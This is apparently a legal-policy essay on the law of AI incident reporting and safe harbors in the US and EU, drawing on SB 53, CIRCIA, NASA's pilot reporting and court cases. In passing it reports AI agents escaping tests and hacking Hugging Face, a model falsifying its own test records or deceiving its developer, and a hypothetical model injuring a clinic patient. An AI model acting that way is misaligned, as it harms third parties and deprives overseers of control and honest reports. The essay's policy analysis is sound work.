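An honest incident report may describe negligence or even a crime. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government can't force people to testify against themselves in a criminal case, but corporations have no such privilege. The Supreme Court decided this in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), after an officer of a company under antitrust investigation refused to hand over its papers. The Court reasoned that the state creates corporations and gives them special powers, so it may examine how they use those powers. An AI company therefore can't refuse to file a report on the ground that a prosecutor might use it.

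The company's engineers do have the privilege against self-incrimination. Suppose an engineer switched off a monitor and the model then injured someone. The company must still report the incident, but the engineer can refuse to answer officials' questions if the answers would be incriminating. Under *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the company must find someone else who can answer for it without risking self-incrimination.

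An individual who runs a business has less protection for business records. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), a fruit wholesaler had to keep sales records under wartime price controls. The government demanded the records and prosecuted him for making customers buy other goods along with scarce ones. The Supreme Court held five to four that the privilege against self-incrimination doesn't cover records that a valid regulation requires a business to keep, a rule known as the *required-records doctrine*.

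The Court refused to extend the doctrine to two laws in 1968. In *Marchetti v. United States*, professional gamblers had to register with the tax service, although gambling was illegal in nearly every state and prosecutors could see the register. In *Haynes v. United States*, a man had to register a sawn-off shotgun that he already possessed illegally. The Court held that the government couldn't punish people for failing to register if they properly claimed the privilege. Unlike the wholesaler's records, these registrations served little purpose except to identify people who were probably breaking the law.

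An AI incident report resembles a report of a car accident. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that required drivers involved in accidents to stop and leave their names. Four of the five justices in the majority stressed that the law covered all drivers and that most accidents aren't crimes. Likewise, training a large model is legal, and most incidents involving one probably aren't crimes.

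That could change if a government banned some training. Under the MIRI draft agreement, a training run above 10^24 operations would be illegal. A law requiring individuals to declare such runs would force them to incriminate themselves, much like the registration requirements in *Marchetti* and *Haynes*. The law could still require corporations to declare them.

The Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination doesn't protect chatbot users when a company reports their conversations. As the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Shultz*, a third party that produces evidence incriminating someone doesn't violate that person's privilege, because the government hasn't forced that person to say anything.

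### Facts, opinions and compelled speech

The First Amendment includes a right not to speak, so companies can challenge laws that make them publish information. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts use. Under strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive, the government must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech such as advertising, requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. The most lenient test allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures that reasonably relate to a substantial interest and don't impose an undue burden.

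The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to mention the costs.

In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018), the Court ruled against a California law that required certain pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion was a controversial topic.

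The Ninth Circuit has since blocked two California laws under strict scrutiny. One required social media companies to report how they handle subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. The other required online services to report on the risks their products pose to children, a duty that the court thought required them to give opinions about harmful content. But in 2019 the court upheld a city's rule that shops must warn customers about radiation from phones carried in a pocket, even though the danger was disputed.

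A lawsuit over California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish general summaries of their AI training data, may show how these decisions apply to AI companies. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued to block the law. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend it, but he used intermediate scrutiny instead of the lenient test and said that xAI might have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case develops.

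On November 18, the company asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse that decision, and the court had published no ruling ten days later (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling broad enough to undo other transparency laws. Simpson, writing for the privacy association IAPP, notes that xAI also sued over Colorado's AI Act in April. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act seem not to have faced a similar lawsuit by late 2026.

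The parts of SB 53 that require facts, such as the date of an incident and a plain description of it, would be easier to defend than the parts that require judgments, such as whether a model's deception materially increased catastrophic risk. The assessments of catastrophic risk that large developers must summarise are also judgments, and they resemble the blocked reports on risks to children. California could argue that these assessments have nothing to do with politics. But courts have also struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk, and experts disagree at least as much about catastrophic risk from AI.

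A climate case suggests a similar division. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. Reporting a developer's compute total is like reporting a company's own emissions, since both measure something the company did, while assessing catastrophic risk is more like forecasting how climate change might affect a company's finances.

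SB 53's incident reports may also be legally safer because they go to the state in confidence, while most of these disputes concern statements to the public. But confidentiality isn't a complete defence. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors, although the state promised not to publish them. California collected the names from tens of thousands of charities and rarely used them to start an investigation. The decision protected donors' freedom of association, which a compute total hardly affects, but a state that collected reports from thousands of AI companies and ignored nearly all of them could face the same criticism.

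### Lu's argument about cloud companies

Lu uses the Fourth and First Amendments to argue that a government can probably make cloud companies report compute figures, but probably can't make them open their customers' data. She first notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their data and keep the keys. They also offer confidential computing, in which special hardware protects the data even while the chips process it. A law that made them find out what a customer's model can do might therefore require access they have deliberately given up.

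Lu separates content from business records, such as payment details, internet addresses, usage logs and the amount of computing a customer bought. Under the third-party doctrine, customers probably have no Fourth Amendment protection for these records. Providers would also struggle to object under the First Amendment, because the information is factual and they already collect it. The First Amendment result changes if a provider must judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks, because that judgment is partly an opinion.

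Training data and other files that a customer encrypts are content. Lu compares encrypting them to locking a briefcase, and cites *Carpenter* and other phone cases to argue that customers can reasonably expect privacy even for files on someone else's computers. Courts disagree about whether customers lose that protection by agreeing to a provider's terms of service. None of the three companies says in its terms that it will monitor content for the police.

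If a law ordered providers to inspect this content, Lu thinks courts might treat them as government agents. The big providers don't appear to examine the models that customers train, so they could hardly claim to be inspecting the models for their own reasons. They might, however, point to their existing rules against malicious use. Lu thinks the 2024 cloud proposal would have avoided this problem because it required providers only to report what they knew, not to search.

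Finally, a provider might have to write a decryption tool or build a back door to inspect a customer's encrypted files. Lu calls this compelled speech, because courts have treated some computer code as expression and because a back door would contradict the provider's public promises. The law would then face strict scrutiny, which Lu expects it to fail because it would expose every customer's data to catch a few who could evade it by encrypting the files themselves. She therefore recommends that laws require objective compute figures, but concedes that the system may be less useful to regulators if they receive less information.

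### Where the argument is weakest

The claim about compelled speech is the hardest to accept. One of Lu's main cases, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), concerned a professor who wanted to publish encryption code for people to learn from, whereas nobody learns from a decryption tool running inside a data centre. Lu replies that encryption expresses a company's views about privacy, but many ordinary product features express a view in that sense. Since 1994, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act has required phone companies to design their networks so that police can carry out wiretaps. If a court accepted Lu's reasoning, phone companies could presumably challenge that law too.

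Even if a provider counts as a government agent, its searches are unlawful only if they are unreasonable. Under *Skinner* and *Patel*, the government can sometimes search for safety or regulatory reasons without an ordinary criminal warrant. Congress could let a provider or its customer contest each request before a neutral official. That might justify examining one customer's training records after a suspicious run, but it wouldn't justify opening every customer's files. Lu's objection is much stronger against access to everything than against a specific request.

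The phone cases are also an imperfect match because they protect individuals' private lives, while a customer training a frontier model is usually a corporation. *Patel* shows that businesses can object to searches of their records, but *Shultz* suggests that the law protects their privacy less. The law professor Orin Kerr has argued that encryption can't create a reasonable expectation of privacy because it resembles translating a text into another language. Lu's answer is better, since someone can learn a foreign language but can't realistically guess a good encryption key.

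Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, also want narrow limits on what monitoring collects, but their limits differ from Lu's. They would let software built into chips record whether a run crossed a compute threshold, or take snapshots of the model's weights, but not collect the training data. Weights are content under Lu's distinction, and they are among a developer's most valuable secrets. A threshold alert would satisfy both proposals, but a snapshot would be hard to reconcile with Lu's unless it stayed with the developer and the inspector received only proof that it matched a declared run.

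Both articles discuss the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple. A judge ordered Apple to help the FBI bypass the security of an iPhone used by an attacker in San Bernardino, California. Apple challenged the order, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled the question. Bernabei and colleagues take this as a warning that companies will resist, but they are still fairly optimistic because the largest AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments and said they were willing to work with the government. That is weak evidence that the companies would accept compulsory monitoring, since they can withdraw from voluntary commitments.

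### Proportionality in Europe

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. Under Article 52, any limit on these rights must have a basis in law, leave their essence intact, and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The Court of Justice applies this test strictly to surveillance.

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court struck down the Data Retention Directive, which made phone and internet companies keep everyone's data for between six months and two years. The Court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, and that the directive left the essence of privacy intact because it didn't cover the content of messages. But it found that keeping this much data went further than strictly necessary, and that the directive didn't require a court or independent body to approve officials' access.

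The Swedish phone company Tele2 stopped keeping the data after that ruling, and its regulator ordered it to resume. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court held that EU law also forbids national laws that require general retention to fight crime. It allowed targeted retention if objective evidence linked the people or places to serious crime.

The Court made exceptions in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case brought by a French digital rights group. A government may order general retention for a limited time if it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable, and if a court or independent body can review the order. In 2024, in another case brought by the group, the Court let France keep IP addresses to identify people who illegally shared copyrighted works, if the authorities stored the data in a way that prevented them from building a detailed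 picture of anyone's life.

An AI law that made cloud companies keep detailed records of every customer's activity, in case one of them trained a dangerous model, would closely resemble general data retention. Applying the requirement only above a high compute threshold would make it targeted. A government might use a serious AI threat to justify a broader temporary order, but it would have to show that the threat was real.

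Articles 7 and 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights mainly protect human beings. In *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010), a case about published lists of farm subsidies, the EU Court of Justice held that a company can rely on these articles only so far as its official name identifies a person. OpenAI couldn't use these articles to avoid reporting its training compute, but a user could object under them if a report included a private conversation.

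Companies have a general right against arbitrary or disproportionate interference. In *État luxembourgeois v B* (2020), Luxembourg's tax authority ordered a company to provide information about another person's taxes, and national law prevented the company from challenging the order in court. The Court of Justice held that the company must be able to challenge it, a protection similar to the one hotel owners have under *Patel*. The taxpayer had no right to challenge the order directly, because other remedies were available later. A cloud customer might similarly have to wait until its provider had handed over the information before bringing a challenge.

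The European Court of Human Rights has ruled on back doors without treating code as speech. Russia's security service ordered the messaging app Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six terrorism suspects. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the court held that such an order violated the right to private life, because Telegram couldn't decrypt those messages without weakening encryption for everyone. Privacy is a more natural objection to back doors than Lu's, although a company that only wanted to protect its model weights would have a weaker claim.

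### Silence and trade secrets

European companies have a limited right to silence, which American corporations lack. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the European Commission ordered Orkem, a French chemical company, to answer questions about a suspected plastics cartel. The Court of Justice held that Orkem had to provide documents and answer factual questions, even if this helped prove its guilt, but didn't have to admit an infringement that the Commission was required to prove.

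An AI developer must therefore report what its model did, but the developer could probably refuse to confirm that it broke the AI Act. The root cause analysis in the Code of Practice comes close to requiring that admission, because the true cause might be that the company skipped a required test. But a company that signed the Code voluntarily would find it hard to argue that anyone forced it to confess.

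Individuals have a stronger right to silence than companies. Italy's financial regulator fined a man €300,000 for insider trading and another €50,000 for refusing to answer its questions. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the Court held that authorities can't punish individuals for refusing to answer questions when their answers could expose them to criminal liability or to a penalty severe enough to count as criminal. An engineer could therefore refuse to answer such questions about their own conduct, even if the company had to hand over its logs.

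Trade secrets give companies good grounds to ask for confidentiality, but seldom grounds to refuse to report. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets doesn't override laws that require companies to disclose information to public authorities. In the United States, a pesticide maker challenged the government's use and disclosure of its test data in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may owe compensation if it breaks an explicit promise to keep them confidential, but not if the company knew when it submitted the data that the government might disclose it.

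xAI also makes a trade-secret claim against AB 2013, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains. That law requires publication, which can destroy a secret. A company that only has to send its compute total to a confidential government file would have a much weaker claim.

The table applies these cases to the information that an AI law might demand. Most of the entries are predictions.

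| Information demanded | Likely treatment in the United States | Likely treatment in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own compute total | Lawful | Lawful |
| The date and facts of an incident | Lawful, even if they incriminate the company | Lawful, even if they help to prove an infringement |
| A developer's judgment of its model's risks | Doubtful if the developer must publish it; safer in a confidential report | Probably lawful if proportionate |
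| An admission of breaking the law | A company can't refuse; an individual usually can | A company or an individual can refuse |
| A large cloud customer's identity and bill | Probably lawful under the third-party doctrine | Probably lawful above a high compute threshold |
| Constant readings from every customer's chips | Unsettled; corporate customers have weaker objections | Probably unlawful where they reveal individuals' activity, except under a temporary national security order |
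| Users' private conversations | The government probably needs a warrant | Only where strictly necessary, normally with prior independent approval |
| One suspected customer's training data | Probably lawful with a warrant, and perhaps with a subpoena the customer can contest | Probably lawful if proportionate and open to court review |
| A back door into all customers' encrypted data | Probably an unreasonable search; the free speech objection is weaker | Probably unlawful where it weakens individuals' privacy |

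## What the authorities may do with a report

An American company generally can't refuse to report on the grounds that the facts are incriminating, so its protection after filing depends mostly on the law that required the report. Suppose a California developer loses control of a frontier model during internal testing, and the model shuts down equipment at a clinic, injuring a patient. The developer files its form on time and mentions in the short description that engineers ignored two alarms. That detail would help other developers avoid the same mistake, but it would also interest the attorney general and the patient's lawyer.

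### The file in Sacramento

SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risk and whistleblowers' reports from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request state documents. A journalist or a competitor therefore can't use the Act to get them.

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Anonymity is hard to preserve when so few companies file. If the report lists one injury from loss of control and the incident has already been in the news, readers will be able to work out which developer was involved. If the office makes the summary vague enough to prevent this, other developers will learn little from it.

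The statute is much less strict about sharing within government. The emergency office or the attorney general may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, but the statute doesn't restrict what the recipients do with the reports.

It also doesn't stop the attorney general from using a report against the company that filed it. Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation. The grounds include failing to report and, for a large developer, breaking its own published safety framework. If the framework in the example promised that staff would respond to every alarm, the developer's honest description is evidence of a violation, and a vaguer one would have been safer for the company.

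The patient's lawyer might get the report too, because an exemption from public-records requests doesn't override the rules on evidence in lawsuits. The state could ask a judge to protect information it received in confidence, and the judge would weigh the need for confidentiality against the patient's need for the information. The patient could also demand the developer's copy. SB 53 gives that copy no special protection and leaves the developer's other legal duties in place.

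In Illinois, the attorney general receives the form directly, so a developer has to assume from the start that an office it may face in court will read the whole form.

### The file in Europe

The European Commission's template for serious incident reports states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This helps a company that reports before it knows what happened. A regulator could still rely on the facts in the report, for example that two alarms were ignored.

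Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. They may request only data strictly necessary for their work, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. California's law has no similar deletion rule. Article 78 still lets European authorities exchange information and issue warnings, and it does not affect duties to provide information under criminal law. The Commission and member states can also share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it.

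A report on a high-risk system also starts an official process, even if the company only meant to inform the authority. The national authority must notify the Commission immediately and take appropriate measures, such as ordering a recall, within seven days. If the incident involves fundamental rights, the authority must also tell the public bodies that enforce those rights.

When authorities set a fine for an infringement involving a high-risk system, the AI Act requires them to consider whether the company reported the infringement itself. This gives companies a reason to come forward, but the Act doesn't specify how much a report will reduce the fine. Under German data-protection law, if a company reports a leak of personal data, the authorities can use that notification in proceedings to fine the company only with its consent. The AI Act has no such rule for incident reports.

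### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic controller's clearance and descended too early. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines.

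The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over receiving the reports in 1976. NASA's staff read each report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, may phone the pilot for more detail, and then remove names and other identifying information. They add the anonymised report to a public database and send alerts about urgent hazards. The pilot gets back the part of the form with their name, date-stamped as proof of filing.

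Federal regulations forbid the FAA from using these reports in enforcement. If the FAA learns about the pilot's mistake in another way, such as from radar, it can still open a case. But it will waive the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the mistake within 10 days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was incompetent.

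The system protects people who report close calls, but its protection doesn't cover reports of accidents or crimes. NASA forwards those reports, with the names still attached, to the authorities that investigate such events.

That exclusion makes it hard to copy the system into SB 53, where three of the four reportable events require harm. The developer in the clinic example would get no protection under NASA's terms. Only a report that a model had deceived its developer would regularly qualify. An aviation-style safe harbor would be much more useful if California also required reports of near misses, which it doesn't.

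NASA's system is also voluntary. It receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from so many pilots and other aviation workers that removing the name from a report hides its author well. But readers would still recognize a company that runs 1,200 agents in a single hacking test, even with its name removed. A system like this might work better for individual AI engineers, who could tell a neutral body about ignored alarms without their employer's permission.

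Compulsory reporting can also come with protection. A 2001 Danish law required air traffic controllers to report safety problems and generally protected them from punishment if they did so within 72 hours, except after accidents, sabotage or substance abuse. Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control company, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Because the law introduced the duty and the protection together, it's impossible to tell from the increase how much each contributed. More reports also don't necessarily mean greater safety, but the 15 reports from the year before can hardly have covered most of the problems that controllers saw.

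### Companies that report being hacked

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) protects companies instead of individuals. It will require companies in sectors such as energy, health and finance to report serious cyberattacks to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA proposed detailed rules in 2024 and estimated they would cover more than 300,000 organisations. The duties depend on a final rule. In late September, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the law was expected to move forward soon but that key details remained uncertain.

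The statute exempts reports from public-records requests. It also bars federal, state and local regulators from using information they obtained solely through a report to take action against the company that filed it. This ban doesn't apply to a regulator that lets companies meet its own reporting requirements by filing with CISA. Nobody can sue a company merely for filing, and neither the report nor documents created solely to prepare it can be used as evidence in court.

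Even with these limits, federal agencies may use a report to respond to a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, or to prosecute crimes arising from the incident. A regulator can investigate the same attack using evidence from other sources. The company's ordinary logs and emails remain available to people who sue it, because it didn't create them solely for the report.

If a company doesn't report, CISA can ask it for information and, if it doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours, issue a subpoena. If what the company hands over under the subpoena suggests a crime or a breach of regulations, CISA can pass it to prosecutors or the relevant regulator. This gives companies a good reason to file on time, provided they think CISA might otherwise find out about the incident.

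Congress could be generous in CIRCIA because a hacked company is usually the victim of a crime. An AI developer that reports an escaped agent, however, may have caused the harm. In the July attack, CIRCIA's reasoning fits Hugging Face far better than OpenAI.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act | NASA's system | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Frontier developers | Providers of high-risk systems and systemic-risk models | Pilots and other aviation workers, voluntarily | Critical infrastructure companies, once the final rule applies |
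| What the public sees | Anonymised annual summary | Warnings where needed | Reports without names | Anonymised information |
| Can regulators use the report against the filer? | Yes | Yes, though reporting an infringement can reduce a fine for a high-risk system | No, except for accidents and crimes | Generally no, if the report is their only source |
| Can a private plaintiff use it? | Possibly | Possibly, under national law | Rarely, because NASA removes the names | No, but the original logs remain available |

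### The case for a safe harbor, and the victim's case against it

A safe harbor protects a company that reports in good faith from some penalties or liability. The main argument for it is that the authorities often have no other way to learn about the incident. Outsiders may notice when an agent breaks into a website, but probably not when a model falsifies its own test records. A careful lawyer will advise the company not to report the falsification if reporting would lead to a lawsuit and staying silent would have no consequences.

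A safe harbor could also improve the reports companies already have to file. On California's form, a company can explain in detail what went wrong or write a few evasive sentences, and either could satisfy the statute. A company that doesn't fear its report will be used against it is more likely to include details such as an engineer dismissing the alarm because the last 50 had been false, which other companies need to know to fix their own alarms.

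But a promise of leniency can also protect negligent developers. Suppose a developer knows that its isolation software is weak but keeps it because replacing it would delay a product. If the developer gets leniency for every escape it reports within 72 hours, it can keep using the weak software and file a report each time. NASA's five-year rule addresses this problem for pilots, but it would be harder to apply to a company that runs millions of agent sessions, because even a careful company will have repeated incidents. A better condition for leniency might be that the company has fixed the cause of its previous incident.

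Victims have a stronger objection than regulators, since they may have no other way to prove what happened. For example, a 2005 US federal law protects information that hospitals collect to improve patient safety and share with special safety organisations. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the family of a woman who had suffered severe neurological damage asked for the hospital's incident reports, including those about her own treatment. The hospital argued that the federal law let it withhold many of them. The family had to take the dispute to the Florida Supreme Court, which ordered disclosure, partly because state law already required the hospital to keep such records.

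Air accident law offers a compromise. In an American lawsuit for damages, neither side can use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the probable cause of a crash, but both can use its investigators' factual reports. This lets the Board discuss causes frankly while victims' families can still prove what happened. An AI law could similarly keep a company's analysis of an incident out of lawsuits while letting courts see the model's logs, the alarms and the engineers' original messages.

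This would work less well for AI if the company had deleted its logs, because the patient would have no records to request and the company's analysis would still be protected. Safe harbors should therefore apply only if the company keeps the original records long enough for a victim who learns late about an AI's role to request them.

In the EU, by contrast, a directive that member states had to implement by December 9, 2026 lets a court order a manufacturer, including a software company, to disclose evidence if the injured person presents a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective. A European safe harbor for AI reports would conflict with the directive if it also shielded the underlying facts from disclosure.

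Much of the disagreement is about what reports are for. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that governments trying to harmonise cyber reporting should tie it to specific public policy purposes. For the clinic incident, an emergency office needs the location within hours, and other developers need an account of the cause but not the company's name. A prosecutor needs the name and reliable evidence, but can usually wait longer for both. If all of them receive the same form, the company will word it to protect itself from prosecution.

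### California's subpoena and lawsuit

California's response to the Hugging Face attack shows that an authority may have little need for an incident report in order to act. State officials had concluded that SB 53 didn't require one. The attorney general still subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents involving its models (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). On November 16 he sued the company, blaming the attack on its lack of safeguards (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026).

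Even a CIRCIA-style safe harbor probably wouldn't have prevented the lawsuit. It would have protected only information that the state obtained solely from the report, and Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR had all published accounts of the attack. The state could also subpoena OpenAI's original records. Neither CIRCIA nor NASA's system rules out a case over a reported incident, although companies sometimes want a safe harbor to do that.

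Like the British Columbian order for OpenAI's documents, the subpoena followed a known event and named one company. But it may require much more information than California's four-item form, since an investigator can ask for internal messages and logs. A short reporting form therefore doesn't necessarily limit what the state can learn after an incident.

Other developers could conclude from the lawsuit that candour doesn't help, since OpenAI published a detailed account of its failures and the state sued it anyway. They could also conclude that silence wouldn't have protected OpenAI for long, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion. The second lesson seems more accurate about this case, but it won't reassure a company whose agents escaped without anyone outside noticing. The state depends most on a company's honesty in incidents of that kind.

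### Washington warns, then offers relief

The White House has tried both threats and leniency. In October, its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, demanded immediate disclosure of incidents, and its leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on October 15, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

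The warning didn't specify a penalty, and the task force had no legal power to impose one. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) describes it as having no statutory authority or budget and answering to the president and his chief of staff. Its members do have power in their other jobs. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a vice chair of the task force, vowed to use tools including export controls against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate With Government*. Limiting a company's foreign sales could cost it far more than California's $1 million penalty. Without a statute, a company can't know which late report would be serious enough to provoke export controls, or how to avoid them.

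Without a statute, it is also hard to know who will read the reports. Michael is responsible for building the system AI companies will use to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which users get around a model's safeguards. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Another of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which by early October was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that escaped their tests.

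A company that reports an escaped agent to the task force may therefore be informing an official who is already investigating the company for such escapes. NASA's reporting system exists because pilots wouldn't accept a much milder version of this arrangement. METR's findings were among the best public evidence about the July attack, but the FTC's interest in METR may also make outside evaluators more cautious.

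In November, the task force recommended that agencies limit penalties for at least 12 months to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents, according to 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese news report citing an unnamed official. The report calls this a reversal of the October warning. The official said the old standards for taking action over cybersecurity incidents might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information.

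Other accounts describe relief for a different group, companies affected by attacks. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story based on an administration statement, separates national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents from the question of how to let operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a CSIS newsletter, likewise links the recommendation to companies affected by AI-driven attacks. It describes at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith.

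A presidential memo of December 7 supports the second interpretation, though it doesn't rule out the first entirely. It instructs agencies to review their policies on "cybersecurity vulnerabilities, incidents, and reporting", as quoted in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026). The memo covers people and companies that voluntarily report a vulnerability or incident so that others can repair or prevent damage, according to a Korean news report, *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026). It focuses particularly on power, water, health and transport, according to *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information sharing* (The News International, 2026).

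Under those terms, Hugging Face would be an obvious candidate for relief. OpenAI might also qualify for reporting the damage to its own research systems, since an AI developer can be the victim of a cybersecurity incident. It is less clear whether OpenAI could get relief for what its agents did to Hugging Face. The memo's planned safe harbor is for cybersecurity incidents, and many AI incidents are of other kinds. Anthropic's visa applications and false police tip, for example, don't fit it well because neither was a break-in.

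The memo doesn't protect anyone immediately. It gives agencies 12 months to encourage reporting and propose ways to ease liability, whereas the November recommendation was for at least 12 months of flexibility (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing*). Companies remain responsible for fixing the vulnerabilities they report. A memo to federal agencies also can't stop California or an injured person from suing.

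Focusing relief on voluntary reports may give companies more reason to oppose new reporting duties. A company that tells the federal government about an attack it had no duty to disclose could get relief, while SB 53 gives none to a company that files a compulsory report in California. Reports that were protected while voluntary would lose that protection once a new duty made them compulsory.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies that share technical details of threats with the government or one another. Congress extended it in September 2026, but only until December 11, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026). *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries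 want Congress to extend the law's liability protections through 2035.

That law also protects some monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules. Companies need to examine their networks to find attackers, and the law requires them to remove personal information unrelated to a threat before sharing what they find. But if Congress wrote a similar safe harbor for AI incidents and included the monitoring needed to detect them, companies could gain permission to watch their users more closely.

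CISA, the agency that will receive CIRCIA's reports, isn't part of the task force. Experts quoted in Geller's (2026) *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* warn that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. Its absence also leaves officials from intelligence, defence and enforcement to design AI incident reporting, although CISA has spent years preparing a system with written limits on how reports may be used.

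### Three bills that add power to the report

Congress could settle some of this by law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, describes three proposals pending in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much more they would let the government do.

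| Proposal | What the government could see | What it could demand | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Results of model evaluations | No binding federal safety standards | Dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Results of model evaluations | Approval before an advanced model's release | Dangerous models, and any release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Work inside companies, through government evaluators placed there | Limits on how fast capabilities grow | Dangerous models, and progress beyond those limits |

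The power to block a model makes an incident report more useful. California's emergency office may learn from a report that a model escaped its developer's control, but SB 53 doesn't let the office shut the model down. A federal regulator with this power could compare the report with its own test results and block the model before it caused another injury. However, a developer that might accept a $1 million penalty as a business expense would have a strong reason to play down an incident that could take its main product off the market.

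The FRONTIER Act would give the regulator the least to enforce. It would set no binding safety standards, so the regulator couldn't treat a report as evidence that a company had broken one. That might make companies more candid, but they would still know that a serious enough report could get their model blocked.

Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need the regulator's approval to release a model. Officials could ask about every escape and ignored alarm during the model's development, and a developer that wanted to launch soon would be keen to answer. That could reveal more than the threat of fines would. It would help less with models that a company never intends to release, such as the prototype behind the July attack.

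The SAFE AI Act proposes placing government evaluators inside companies, where they might not need to wait for a report. They could see the alarms themselves and notice when a company's account left something out. They would also see a great deal of ordinary work without incident. Of the three proposals, this one relies least on defined events and most on continuous observation, although that observation would focus on AI companies and their staff. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

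The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The patient in the clinic example could then recover damages more easily, which answers part of the objection to safe harbors. But a report that a model had acted unexpectedly and hurt somebody would come close to establishing the company's liability. The draft would therefore need a rule on whether the patient could use the report itself or only the logs it was based on.

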